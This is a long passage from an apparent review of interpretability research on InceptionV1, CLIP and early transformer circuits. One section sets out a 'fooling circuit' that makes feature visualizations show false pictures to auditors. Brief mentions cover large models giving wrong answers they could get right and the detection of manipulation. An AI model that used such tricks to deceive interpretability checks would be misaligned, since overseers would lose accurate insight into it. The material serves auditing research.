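Later researchers found problems with the images. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) points out that the "texture" often included colours and pieces of outline, and that it covered the whole picture, which strengthened it relative to the shape. The human participants chose their answers from silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) found images whose intended shape or texture was unclear.

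*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) removed the conflicting texture from the background only. This raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on altered textures had, without any change to the networks themselves. But the networks may still have relied on texture, since their activity often stayed concentrated on small, richly textured fragments of an object.

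*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) makes the most useful distinction for the circuits work, between which cue wins when a picture's cues conflict and how much a network depends on each cue in ordinary photographs. Pictures with conflicting cues measure only the first. A network can also represent shape in its middle layers when texture decides the final label, so InceptionV1 can have real curve detectors and still call the cat an elephant. The texture results do cast doubt on how much those detectors contribute to the label, which the circuits team never measured.

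### Predicting what excites a neuron

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) was the first paper to test whether optimized images help people predict how neurons in the middle of a network behave. It tested InceptionV1, using the OpenAI group's software and settings.

A participant saw two new photographs and had to pick the one that excited a neuron very strongly; the other had the opposite effect. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The screen also showed nine reference images that strongly excited the neuron and nine that had the opposite effect. These were optimized images in some trials and photographs in others. Ten people who knew about image networks took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 neurons from nine layers. The second had 23 participants, 13 of them laypeople,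 and covered 80 neurons.

| Reference images | Optimized images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: nine of each kind | 82% | 92% |
| Second experiment: nine of each kind | 72% | 91% |
| Second experiment: one strongly exciting image | 65% | 73% |

Without reference images, participants in the first experiment did little better than chance. The optimized images therefore helped, but photographs helped more, and people who used them were also faster and more confident. Someone who knew the answer in 64% of trials and guessed in the rest would score 82%, while someone who knew it in 84% would score 92%.

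The results also bear on the charge of hand-picking. People did only slightly better on neurons chosen for their clear pictures than on random ones, and the difference was not statistically significant, though with only nine chosen neurons the experiment could have missed a modest one. People could usually pick the right photograph for a random neuron, which supports the team's view that the typical neuron is not hopelessly obscure. Laypeople did about as well as experts.

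Photographs arguably had an unfair advantage, because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues replied that the purpose of an explanation is to show how a neuron behaves on natural images. But someone can succeed at this task without knowing what causes the neuron to fire, and researchers had optimized images mainly to identify that cause.

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, 2021) tested that advantage. Participants predicted how covering part of a photograph, such as a dog's head, would change a neuron's activation. They were right 68% of the time with optimized images and 60% without pictures. Simpler kinds of picture helped about as much as optimized images.

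A survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), defines the usefulness of an explanation as the improvement in people's predictions:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{with explanation}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no explanation})$$

By this measure, optimized images scored only 0.08 when people had to judge causes. In the first experiment of 2020, optimized images scored roughly 0.3 and photographs roughly 0.4. The scores are not strictly comparable because the tasks differ, but optimized images should have been best suited to the task on which they scored 0.08.

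Newer methods may do better. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a similar covering test with 174 people, in which the type of visualization affected how often they chose correctly. The test used only neurons in the output layer, whose meaning is already known from the category labels. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) also complain that existing methods often produce unrecognisable pictures. They make optimized images look more like real ones by matching the statistics of the network's activity.

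### Newer networks were no easier to read

Olah had expected networks to become easier to interpret as they improved, at least up to roughly human-level performance. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this by having people make the choice between two photographs for 767 neurons from nine networks. The study collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people. About 76,000 of the responses passed all the quality checks.

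The oldest and smallest network was InceptionV1 itself, also called GoogLeNet. The largest had 89 million parameters, about 13 times as many as GoogLeNet, and some had learned from 400 million captioned images instead of about a million labelled ones. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. With photographs as references, people scored around 80% on every network, and they scored lower on two of the most recent designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, than on GoogLeNet. People scored higher with photographs than with optimized images in every network where the researchers compared the two.

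This counts against Olah's prediction, but only for single neurons. A newer network might represent clear concepts as directions across many neurons, which this test would miss. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) tested features found by sparse autoencoders in six newer models. Participants clicked where they expected a feature to appear in a new image, or described the feature in words. The paper concluded that a more capable model is not necessarily more interpretable.

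In most of the networks, including GoogLeNet, people also did not do noticeably better on early layers than on late ones. The OpenAI team had found the early layers much easier, but it was using a different standard. Someone can recognise a photograph that strongly excites a late neuron without being able to say what the neuron detects or how its weights work.

The most damaging result came when Zimmermann and colleagues made the task harder for two of the networks. They replaced the most extreme test photographs with less extreme ones, starting at the 99th percentile of a neuron's activations, but kept the same reference images. Accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs, and almost to chance when they were optimized images. Neurons that had been easy to predict with the most extreme photographs were not reliably easy to predict with the less extreme ones.

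The researchers considered whether the harder test was unfair, because moderate activations might reflect a different function from strong ones. They thought this unlikely because they found no separate peaks in the distribution of activations. That is weak evidence, since a neuron can respond to two things at overlapping strengths and still produce a single smooth peak. Either way, what excites a neuron most is a poor guide to its ordinary behaviour, as CLIP's Africa neuron had already shown in a single case.

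InceptionV1 was not one of the two networks in the harder test. The researchers estimated that running the easy version on all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 neurons would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. That is little compared with the years of expert work needed to explain the weights, but it would only show which neurons people can recognise from their extreme activations.

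### Pictures that mislead

All these experiments assumed that an optimized image shows at least something the neuron responds to in normal use. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed that someone can alter a network to make this false.

They added a small "fooling circuit" to InceptionV1. Suppose that neuron $F$ detects feathers and neuron $D$ detects doughnuts. A separate classifier, $E$, gives 1 for a photograph and 0 for the artificial images that appear during optimization. With a large constant $k$, the new neuron $A$ computes, in simplified form,

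$$B = \mathrm{ReLU}(D - kE), \qquad C = \mathrm{ReLU}(F - k(1 - E)), \qquad A = B + C$$

The table uses made-up activations and $k = 100$.

| Image | $D$ | $F$ | $E$ | $B$ | $C$ | $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of feathers | 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Photograph of a doughnut | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Artificial image of a doughnut | 8 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Artificial image of feathers | 1 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

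On photographs, $A$ detects feathers. But optimization starts from noise, where $E$ is 0, so it can increase $A$ only by drawing a doughnut. The researchers used this method to give every neuron in the last layer a false picture, and could make one of the pictures show the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy fell slightly, from 69.1% to 68.7%, because $E$ occasionally misclassified a photograph as an artificial image.

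A second method needed no such classifier. Optimized images excite neurons far more strongly than photographs do, so the researchers added units to a ResNet-50 that stay inactive until activations reach those levels. The optimized images for all 512 neurons in one layer then looked nearly the same, and the network's accuracy did not change.

The immediate lesson is that auditors should not rely on such pictures when a company has a reason to hide something. Nobody suggests that Google tampered with InceptionV1. But the trick works because a network can process artificial images differently from photographs, and Geirhos and colleagues then tested whether the unaltered InceptionV1 does this too.

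They optimized an image for each output category and compared the activity it caused in every layer with the activity caused by photographs. On their scale, 1 means that the image resembles photographs of its own category as closely as those photographs resemble one another, and 0 means that it resembles them no more than photographs of another category do. For example, if two cat photographs have a correlation of 0.5, a cat and an aeroplane have 0.2, and the optimized cat has 0.23 with real cats, the score is

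$$\frac{0.23 - 0.2}{0.5 - 0.2} = 0.1$$

The scores were close to zero through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. The image for "cat" therefore activates the cat output largely without activating the earlier neurons that photos of real cats activate.

This is strong evidence against using such an image to explain how InceptionV1 recognises cats. It is weaker evidence about the neurons in the Circuits thread, because the researchers tested only pictures for the final categories. A picture for a curve detector in mixed3b passes through only a few layers before reaching it, and the Circuits team had other evidence that curves in photographs activate that neuron.

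Geirhos and colleagues also proved that no refinement of the method can make it reliable for every network. A function's highest and lowest points do not determine its values in between. For example, for $x$ between 0 and 1, the function $f(x) = x$ is lowest at 0 and highest at 1. So is a function that stays at 0 up to $x = 0.9$ and then rises in a straight line to 1. But at 0.9 the first function gives 0.9 and the second gives 0. Someone who knows only the extremes can always guess the value halfway between the highest and lowest, and will never be wrong by more than half the range. The proof shows that for neural networks in general, no other way of guessing can guarantee a smaller error.

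The theorem is only about guarantees, so optimized images can still be informative about many actual neurons, and the 82% suggests that they are. Looking only at the top photographs leaves the same gap. The hand-sorting of photographs for curve detector 3b:379 avoided it by covering the whole range of activations.

### Pictures as names

In its 2020 overview of the early layers, the team used optimized images only as names for neurons, like variable names in a computer program. It expected to support its claims about neurons with several kinds of evidence, and it had never said that an optimized image fully describes a neuron.

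This is a good answer to the fooling circuit. Anyone who compared the altered neuron's picture with its top photographs would see a doughnut in one and feathers in the others, and the extra connections would be visible in the weights. But the defence is incomplete, because other researchers have shown how to manipulate the top photographs too, as Geirhos and colleagues note. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimized images to form hypotheses but not to confirm them, and always alongside other methods, which is close to what the team said it was doing.

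The reply also somewhat weakens the case made by the 2020 experiment, since a name can be useful even if a photograph would be a better guide. Borowski and colleagues did not test the two together. But Olah and colleagues sometimes claimed more for the pictures than the comparison to names suggests. They wrote that optimized images establish a causal link, and that together with dataset examples they are "already quite a strong argument". In the covering experiment, the pictures gave people little help in judging causes.

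The reply is weakest against the harder test of 2023. Optimized images and top photographs both come from the extremes of a neuron's activity, so combining them cannot show what the neuron does at moderate levels. The team had filled this gap for 3b:379 and a few neurons in CLIP. For most other neurons, its main additional evidence was the largest weights. These show a neuron's main inputs, but the team rarely used them to predict its response to a particular photograph.

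More pictures cannot answer the objection from Morcos and colleagues either. A neuron may detect exactly what it is named for and still have no effect on the label, and testing this requires removing the neuron. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) included this kind of check in their method in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*. They interpret a feature, change its value inside the network, and see whether the output changes as predicted.

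## 2024 to 2026: new attempts on InceptionV1 and CLIP

If InceptionV1 stores some features as combinations of neurons, as the theory of superposition predicts, researchers must find those combinations before they can finish explaining the network. In 2024 Liv Gorton, then at the San Francisco company Cellware Labs, applied sparse autoencoders, which had worked on language models, to InceptionV1. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. Other researchers have since used sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1's middle layers and on CLIP, and have looked for ways to extract circuits without tracing them by hand.

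### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let $x$ be the list of a layer's activations at one position in an image. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, describe two steps. The encoder computes how strongly each feature is present, and the decoder rebuilds the activations from those strengths:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

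The list $f$ is usually longer than $x$, because researchers expect to find more features than neurons. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts both tables and the constants to reduce

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total activity of the features, which favours explanations that use few of them, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could reconstruct its input perfectly by giving each neuron its own feature, and we would learn nothing new.

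In a made-up example, a layer has two neurons with activations of 3 and 4, $\lambda$ is 2 and there are no constants. The autoencoder has three features. Two each stand for a single neuron, and the third stands for cars and has the direction (0.6, 0.8).

| Active features | Rebuilt activity | Error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Neuron 1 at 3, neuron 2 at 4 | (3, 4) | 0 | 14 | 14 |
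| Car at 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Car at 4 | (2.4, 3.2) | 1 | 8 | 9 |

The car feature works better because it accounts for both neurons at once. But its best strength is 4, while the activity corresponds to 5, because the penalty makes the autoencoder understate features that are really there. A higher $\lambda$ leads to fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Researchers don't tell the autoencoder what to look for, but they choose $\lambda$ and the number of features, and they still have to work out what each feature means.

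### The missing curve detectors

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained autoencoders on the five early layers that the OpenAI team had sorted neuron by neuron. Each autoencoder had between two and eight times as many features as input neurons. Gorton sampled activations from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph, favouring positions with strong activity because most positions show background and barely activate the layer. Each autoencoder processed about five billion lists of activations during training.

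To save computing time, Gorton used only one branch of each "mixed" layer: the three-by-three branch of mixed3a, and the five-by-five branch of mixed3b, which contains the curve neurons. Gorton reasoned that a feature would probably appear in the branch whose grid size suited it best. This left out 512 of the 1,056 neurons in the five layers. Gorton also had to repair the network, because a widely used copy of InceptionV1 differed from the original in one normalisation step, which significantly changed its behaviour.

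Gorton then repeated the 2020 test with drawn curves. Some features responded much as the known curve neurons do. Others responded most strongly at orientations for which the team had found no neuron, filling several gaps in the family. The drawings are a fair test because the autoencoder had trained only on photographs. They are weaker evidence about whether the network treats the new orientations as separate features, since a curve halfway between the preferred angles of two neurons excites both a little, and an autoencoder can give that combination its own feature.

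The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into separate features. The OpenAI team had been unable to categorise neuron 44 of conv2d1, and the autoencoders showed that it contributes to features for edges, colour contrast and gradual changes of brightness. A mixed3b neuron that responds most strongly to boundaries with fur on one side split into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur.

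The most striking case was neuron 359 of mixed3b, a double curve detector. It split mainly into three features, one for each of its two curves and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with a higher $\lambda$. As $\lambda$ rose, the double feature's strongest activation fell and the single-curve features' strongest activations grew. This supports the suspicion, but it also means that the list of features depends partly on the researcher's choice of $\lambda$.

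Gorton looked at photographs from ten levels of activation for every feature, which avoids the main weakness of looking only at those that activate it most. Gorton still called the paper a "very early report". It presents examples that Gorton thought were typical but did not try to show were typical systematically. It does not sort all the new features into families or work out the weights between them.

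### Finding families automatically

In the original project, researchers had to notice for themselves when neurons were rotated copies of one another. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) automated this step for InceptionV1's mixed3b layer. A crosscoder is an autoencoder that reconstructs several related sets of activations from one list of features. Gorton ran InceptionV1 on 32 versions of each photograph (16 rotations and their mirror images) and recorded the layer's activations at the matching point in each. Gorton then trained the crosscoder to predict all 32 sets of activations from the unaltered photograph's set alone.

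Each feature therefore has a direction made up of 32 blocks, one per version. Rotating a feature only requires moving its blocks along, so a computer can check whether two features are copies by trying every transformation $g$:

$$S_{ij} = \max_{g}\, \cos\big(d_i,\, g(d_j)\big)$$

Here $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the two features' directions. A score of 1 means some rotation or reflection turns one exactly into the other.

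When Gorton grouped the features by this score, the clusters largely matched the families the OpenAI team had assembled by hand and were more distinct than those from an ordinary autoencoder. The blocks within a single feature also show its symmetry, since a line feature's blocks repeat after half a turn and a curve feature's repeat only after a full turn. But a person still had to name the clusters, and the method would probably help less in later layers, where mirrored pairs largely replace rotated copies.

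### Whether a curve is ten features or one

The OpenAI team found ten curve neurons. Gorton found more curve features with an autoencoder, and a larger one might find still more, because orientation is continuous and an autoencoder has to divide it among separate directions.

Suppose curves of every orientation form a circle in the space of activations, and only one feature may fire at a time. With ten evenly spaced feature directions, the worst-placed curve is 18 degrees from the nearest direction, which leaves a squared error of $\sin^2 18° \approx 0.095$. Twenty directions reduce this to 0.024, and forty to 0.006. Each added direction reduces the error slightly, so training favors adding more.

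Michaud and colleagues worked out when this would become a problem. If feature $i$ occurs with frequency $p_i$ and gets $n_i$ directions, which leave a loss of $L_i(n_i)$, the autoencoder as a whole minimises

$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i)$$

In a made-up example, curves occur at 10% of positions, and one more curve direction would lower the loss at those positions by 0.01, which reduces the average loss by 0.001. A rare feature occurs at 0.05% of positions, and a direction for it would lower the loss there by 1, which reduces the average loss by 0.0005. The autoencoder therefore adds another curve direction and misses the rare feature. In one simulation with a single feature of this continuous kind, an autoencoder with 100 million directions found only 3 million features.

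Michaud and colleagues could not tell whether this happens in real networks. In an autoencoder with 7,680 features trained on mixed3b, a meaningful share of the directions were almost identical to their nearest neighbour, but these may have been duplicates. In tests where the features also varied in strength, which is more realistic, the autoencoders stopped at about two directions per dimension, or four for a circle.

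Fel and colleagues adapted the sparse autoencoder to continuous features. Their version groups the directions into blocks and limits how many blocks can be active, but an active block can use all its directions. A feature can then be a manifold, a curved region with positions inside it. On artificial data with known features, some of them curved, the block versions recovered 93% to 97% of a feature's variation on average, compared with about 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

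In InceptionV1, a single block stayed active for drawn curves at every orientation. Fel and colleagues had given it 16 dimensions, far more than the two that a circle needs, and then looked at how it used them. As the orientation $\theta$ goes through a full turn, the block's output traces a closed loop, which can be expressed as a sum of waves:

$$m(\theta) = \sum_{\omega} \big(a_\omega \cos \omega\theta + b_\omega \sin \omega\theta\big)$$

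The wave with $\omega = 1$ accounts for 59% of the variation and distinguishes every orientation. The second accounts for 18% and is the same for a curve and its 180-degree rotation. The third accounts for 12% and repeats every 120 degrees. Fel and colleagues think the second wave explains why some families of curve neurons repeat after half a turn. Any closed loop can be described this way, so the formula alone is weak evidence, but the concentration in three waves differed greatly from a random baseline.

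On this account, curves are one feature. The ten neurons are still real steps in the computation, because ReLU acts on each one separately and the next layer's weights connect to them individually. But the result conflicts with *Zoom In*, which defined a feature as a single direction. Curves may not be a special case. In DINOv3, a much newer vision model from Meta, the average block used between two and four dimensions, regardless of how many were available.

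### Into the middle layers

*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) moved on to the five layers from mixed4a to mixed4e, for which the OpenAI team had published no taxonomy. Gorton had noticed that many features spread over several branches, so Bozoukov trained autoencoders on whole layers. These autoencoders keep the 32 strongest features at each position and set the rest to zero, instead of using a penalty.

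The branches again specialise in different features. The five-by-five branches of mixed4b and mixed4c mostly contain features for animals in a certain place or facing a certain way, and the one in mixed4d has features for particular species. Colour features in mixed4d rely heavily on the one-by-one branch.

Bozoukov also traced a small circuit. In mixed4b, one feature for animals facing left and another for animals facing right both lead to a feature for animals' faces in mixed4c. That feature leads to features for fluffy white dogs and for dogs' legs in mixed4d. The first step resembles the dog-head circuit of 2020, which also merged a left and a right pathway. To find each link, Bozoukov removed the activity most closely related to a feature and looked for what changed most in the next layer. This is evidence of a connection but does not explain the weights that produce it.

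Bozoukov gave examples but no full taxonomy. At 16 features per neuron, the autoencoders for these five layers would have 46,336 features, compared with 2,896 neurons. At five minutes each, one person would need almost two working years to study the features, compared with about 12 weeks for every neuron in the main layers. Some features would be duplicates or would never fire, but there would still be many more units to study, even if each was easier to interpret.

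### Extracting circuits automatically

Researchers who find better features still have to explain the weights between them. The Circuits team chose which connections to show in the thread's hand-drawn diagrams, and readers could not tell how much of a neuron's behaviour those connections accounted for. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) raised this objection in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* and proposed calculating which connections to include.

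They gave a score to every kernel, the small grid of weights that connects one neuron to another in the next layer. The score estimates how much the kernel matters to a target neuron $f$:

$$S = \frac{1}{HW} \sum_{h,w} \left| a_{h,w}\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_{h,w}} \right|$$

Here $a_{h,w}$ is the kernel's output at one of $H \times W$ positions, and the derivative measures how much $f$ would change if that output changed slightly. Hamblin and colleagues kept the kernels with the highest scores, deleted the rest without retraining the network, and compared the neuron's responses to 2,000 photographs before and after.

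For one neuron in AlexNet, 13 of the 12,864 kernels leading to it were enough to produce responses highly correlated with its original ones. The circuit mainly detects a magenta dot, although the neuron's optimized image suggests something more complicated. Other neurons were harder to reduce this way, because their behaviour changed quickly as the researchers removed kernels.

Hamblin and colleagues also used the method to test polysemantic neurons. One neuron, in a version of AlexNet trained to rely on fewer connections, fires for terriers' faces and for metal cylinders with horizontal lines. The researchers extracted one circuit using the terrier images and another using the cylinder images. As they removed more kernels, each circuit lost its response to the other kind of image well before it lost its response to its own kind. The two circuits shared their early kernels but diverged after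 the first layer. When the researchers divided the images at random instead, the two circuits were much the same. This neuron therefore seems to combine two separate computations rather than respond to a hidden property that terriers share with metal.

Two Harvard studies in 2025 extended the approach to all 1,000 of AlexNet's output categories. In their substitution test, a pruned circuit supplies the score for one category while the intact network supplies the other 999. The researchers count how often images from that category still get the right label, then subtract false alarms.

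Andrade and Konkle (2025), in *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, report an average "circuit sparsity" of 45.3%, which in Hamblin's usage means the share of connections kept. On new images, these circuits reached 47.5% accuracy, or 90.9% of the unpruned network's 52.3%. Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle (2025), in *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, found circuits that needed far fewer connections. Keeping a median of 5.0% was enough to reach 85% of the unpruned network's accuracy, and accuracy peaked at 188% of the unpruned level with a median of 13.3%.

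These results are hard to reconcile, because the second study got its best accuracy with far fewer connections than the first kept. Andrade and colleagues suggest that the full network needs inhibition to settle conflicts between competing pathways, and that pruning removes some of that inhibition. Whatever the reason, the pruned circuit does almost twice as well as the original network, so it is not a faithful copy.

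The circuits are also too large to read. Even 5% of AlexNet's 60 million parameters is 3 million, or 60 times as many as in the hand-built curve circuit, and nobody has described what most of them do. The test also replaces only one category's score at a time, so it does not show that 1,000 such circuits could together replace the network.

*Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) applies automatic extraction to a newer design, the vision transformer. It treats the network as a graph of components and searches for connections that are sufficient to recognise a category, by comparing activity on images with and without evidence of the object. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) apply sparse autoencoders to each neuron's contribution to the output rather than its activation. This addresses the old objection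 that a neuron can fire without affecting the label. In the image classifiers they studied, contributions became sparser from layer to layer, and they could use these patterns to change the network's output.

### Taking CLIP apart

Much of the later work on CLIP has used versions whose image side is a transformer. There, each attention head adds its result to a running total. The final list $v$ for an image is therefore a sum, and so is its match with the list $t$ for a phrase:

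$$t \cdot v = \sum_h t \cdot v_h + \text{the remaining components}$$

In 2023 Yossi Gandelsman and colleagues used this to describe the heads in words. For each head, they searched a large set of phrases for the few that best captured how its contribution varied between images. Some heads specialised in a property such as shape, colour or location. The method is unusually direct because CLIP represents images and phrases in the same space. But it covers only what a head adds to the final sum, not its effects on later layers.

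Sparse autoencoders can divide CLIP's activity more finely than that. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly trained them on the image side alone, so the features lose their connection to text. The paper instead trains a new CLIP with sparse features from the start, and the resulting model remained competitive on ordinary tasks. This may be a good way to build a readable model, but it does not explain the CLIP that OpenAI released.

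Researchers also disagree about how to tell whether an autoencoder's features are interpretable. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and dataset. The models included SigLIP, which learned from captions as CLIP did. Every autoencoder rebuilt its model's activity well, accounting for 89% to 99% of the variation.

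To score the features, Chiaburu and colleagues adapted a test from research on language models. A captioning model describes each square of a four-by-four grid over the image. A language model uses these descriptions and the feature's activity to form a hypothesis about what the feature responds to, then uses that hypothesis to predict the activity on other images. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activity. Average scores for the 27 combinations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43.

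The scores did not correlate strongly with reconstruction quality or with the other usual measures of interpretability, nor did most of those measures correlate strongly with one another. A good reconstruction therefore does not guarantee that people can understand the features. The low scores are harder to interpret, because captions lose visual detail and a low-scoring feature may still be clear to someone looking at the images. A comparison with human judgement involved sixteen people but only two features. Across 14 images, the correlation between their scores and the language model's was 0.62, with a wide margin of error.

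### Automatic labels and the state of the work in December 2026

Nobody has published a complete explanation of InceptionV1 or any other image classifier of its size. Bozoukov suggested automatic labelling as a next step, and several groups have since worked on it. *LINE* (2026) uses a language model and an image generator to propose a label for a neuron and refine it over several rounds. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) adds contrasting examples to the images a model uses to derive a label, and tests this on neurons in two ResNets and on autoencoder features from CLIP. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) applies a similar approach to monkeys' visual neurons, using AI models to propose hypotheses and test them on a simulated copy of each neuron.

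Checking the labels has become cheaper too. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) had people evaluate five automatic methods for explaining vision neurons, and used a more efficient design that cut the estimated cost from $108,000 to $720.

These tools still have trouble with the polysemantic neurons that slowed the original project. LINE, for example, may find one of a neuron's meanings and miss the others. Labeling large numbers of neurons also takes a lot of computation. No one has yet reported building the readable, equally accurate replacement network that Gabriel Goh proposed in 2019.

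## 2021 to 2026: the move to language models

By the time Gorton returned to InceptionV1 in 2024, Chris Olah had spent about three years on language models, which learn to predict the next word of a text. He had left OpenAI with Dario Amodei and others to found Anthropic, which focused its interpretability work on language from the start. Olah brought with him the aim of explaining a whole network, and it remained the main goal of Anthropic's interpretability team until about the end of 2025.

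### The reasons Olah gave

When Olah spoke to 80,000 Hours in 2021, Anthropic had 17 staff and he had switched to language models "very recently". He worked on large models mainly for safety. He thought they were probably the greatest source of AI risk in the foreseeable future, and that they had problems smaller models could not show. For example, some of the largest language models gave wrong answers to questions they were demonstrably able to answer correctly. Small models could barely produce coherent text, so researchers could not study this behaviour in them. He also estimated that safety researchers who depend on other people's large models work one to three years behind the newest ones.

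Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), also says the founders decided to focus on language when they started the company. Neither of them mentions being stuck on InceptionV1.

Superposition probably did not defeat the vision project or drive the team to language models. Olah did worry about it. He told 80,000 Hours that features might hide "between the neurons", a little in each, where someone studying single neurons would hardly see them. But he raised this as a problem for the work ahead, and he feared scale most. The largest language models had hundreds of billions of parameters, at least two million times as many as the curve circuit. Moving to language models was a poor way to escape either problem. However, Olah was recruiting for Anthropic in that interview, so he had some reason to stress the promise of the new subject over the troubles of the old one.

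He also studied circuits to show that people can understand neural networks at all, so that society would think the effort worth paying for. A few circuits explained very well can show that, and explaining another thousand neurons in an old classifier would have added little. This may be why leaving InceptionV1 unfinished did not bother him more.

To deal with scale, he still counted on symmetry and on better models having clearer features. Researchers might also use larger structures to decide which parts of a model to study closely. If the stakes were high enough, society could assign 1,000 people to the work. He was least keen on having AI systems do the analysis, partly because he liked the idea of people understanding the models themselves.

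Olah also described what interpretability could offer at different levels of success. In the best case, people would understand everything in a powerful AI system and could be confident that it contained nothing unsafe. Otherwise, they might understand one part of it, such as its social reasoning, well enough to tell whether it was manipulating someone. If even that was too hard, they might still sometimes catch problems and learn how common they were.

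### Models small enough to write out

The Circuits team had started with a full-sized, prize-winning classifier and explained pieces of it. Modern language models were so large and complex that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, started with the simplest models they could make and planned to work up from there.

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token gets a list of numbers, and every layer adds its results to that list. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Attention layers contain heads that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. MLP layers, which alternate with the attention layers, contain ordinary neurons and process each token separately. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 layers of each kind. Elhage and colleagues studied models with at most two attention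 layers and no MLP layers.

A model with no layers only multiplies two tables of weights. The first turns the current token into numbers, and the second turns those numbers into a score for every possible next token. The model can learn only which token tends to follow which. After "Barack", for example, it can raise the score of "Obama".

With one attention layer, the score for a next token $c$ after the current token $b$ becomes

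$$\text{score}(c) = D_{b,c} + \sum_h \sum_a A^h_{b,a}\, V^h_{a,c}$$

Here $D$ is the table from the model with no layers. For each head $h$, $A^h_{b,a}$ is the share of attention that $b$ gives to a token $a$ in the text so far, and $V^h_{a,c}$ is how much full attention to $a$ would raise the score for $c$. Apart from some minor simplifications, the equation is exact. There was no comparable equation for InceptionV1, because multiplying weights through its layers meant ignoring ReLU.

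The equation also predicts a kind of mistake. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a head gives half its attention to "keep" when the current token is "in" or "at", and that full attention to "keep" raises the scores for both "mind" and "bay" by 4. Both scores then rise by 2 after either "keep … in" or "keep … at". This helps the model predict the common phrases "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", but it also raises the scores for the wrong endings in "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". The head can't avoid this because what it copies from "keep" doesn't depend on the current token.

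The researchers found that two layers allow a model to form what they called induction heads, which continue a sequence that has appeared before. If a text mentions "Ada Quill" and, a page later, "Ada" again, an induction head helps the model predict "Quill" as the next word.

1. A head in the first layer adds to each token some information about the token before it. "Quill" now carries the information that it came after "Ada".
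2. At the second "Ada", a head in the second layer looks for a token that came after "Ada". It finds "Quill".
3. The same head copies "Quill", which raises its score as the next token.

To test this, Elhage and colleagues gave the model a sequence of random tokens, repeated three times. Random tokens have no grammar or meaning, so a head that finds the right place must be matching the repetition. The drawn curves served much the same purpose in the InceptionV1 work. They also checked the weights and concluded that these heads did match identical tokens and copy what they found, though they weren't sure their way of summarising the weights was the best. Olah later reported a bug in the team's software. It affected only one diagram, but the heads in the two-layer model turned out to interact more than the paper had suggested.

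The approach gave the researchers a much fuller account of their models than anyone had of InceptionV1, but those models had no practical use. The account mattered only if the same mechanisms also appeared in models that people used. Elhage and colleagues did find many induction heads in large models, which was encouraging. However, MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and many attention heads interact with them. The researchers therefore estimated that their method could explain less than a third of the parameters in a normal model.

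### What changed and what stayed the same

In InceptionV1, someone looking at the grid of weights between two curve detectors can see a curve, but a picture of the weights between two features in a language model shows nothing recognizable.

The residual stream is even harder to read. Rotating it, along with every table of weights that connects to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Its individual numbers therefore have no special meaning, and a researcher can't study them one at a time as the Circuits team studied neurons. The stream also combines the output of many more neurons than it has dimensions. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions 100 to 1. By comparison, the narrow layer that made one branch of mixed3b hard to read reduced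 its input only eightfold.

Researchers also lost feature visualization, which optimizes an image through small changes to its pixels. Tokens are discrete, so an optimizer can't move one slightly from "cat" towards "dog". To learn what a neuron or feature in a language model detects, researchers mostly read passages of text that activate it, the counterpart of dataset examples for image networks.

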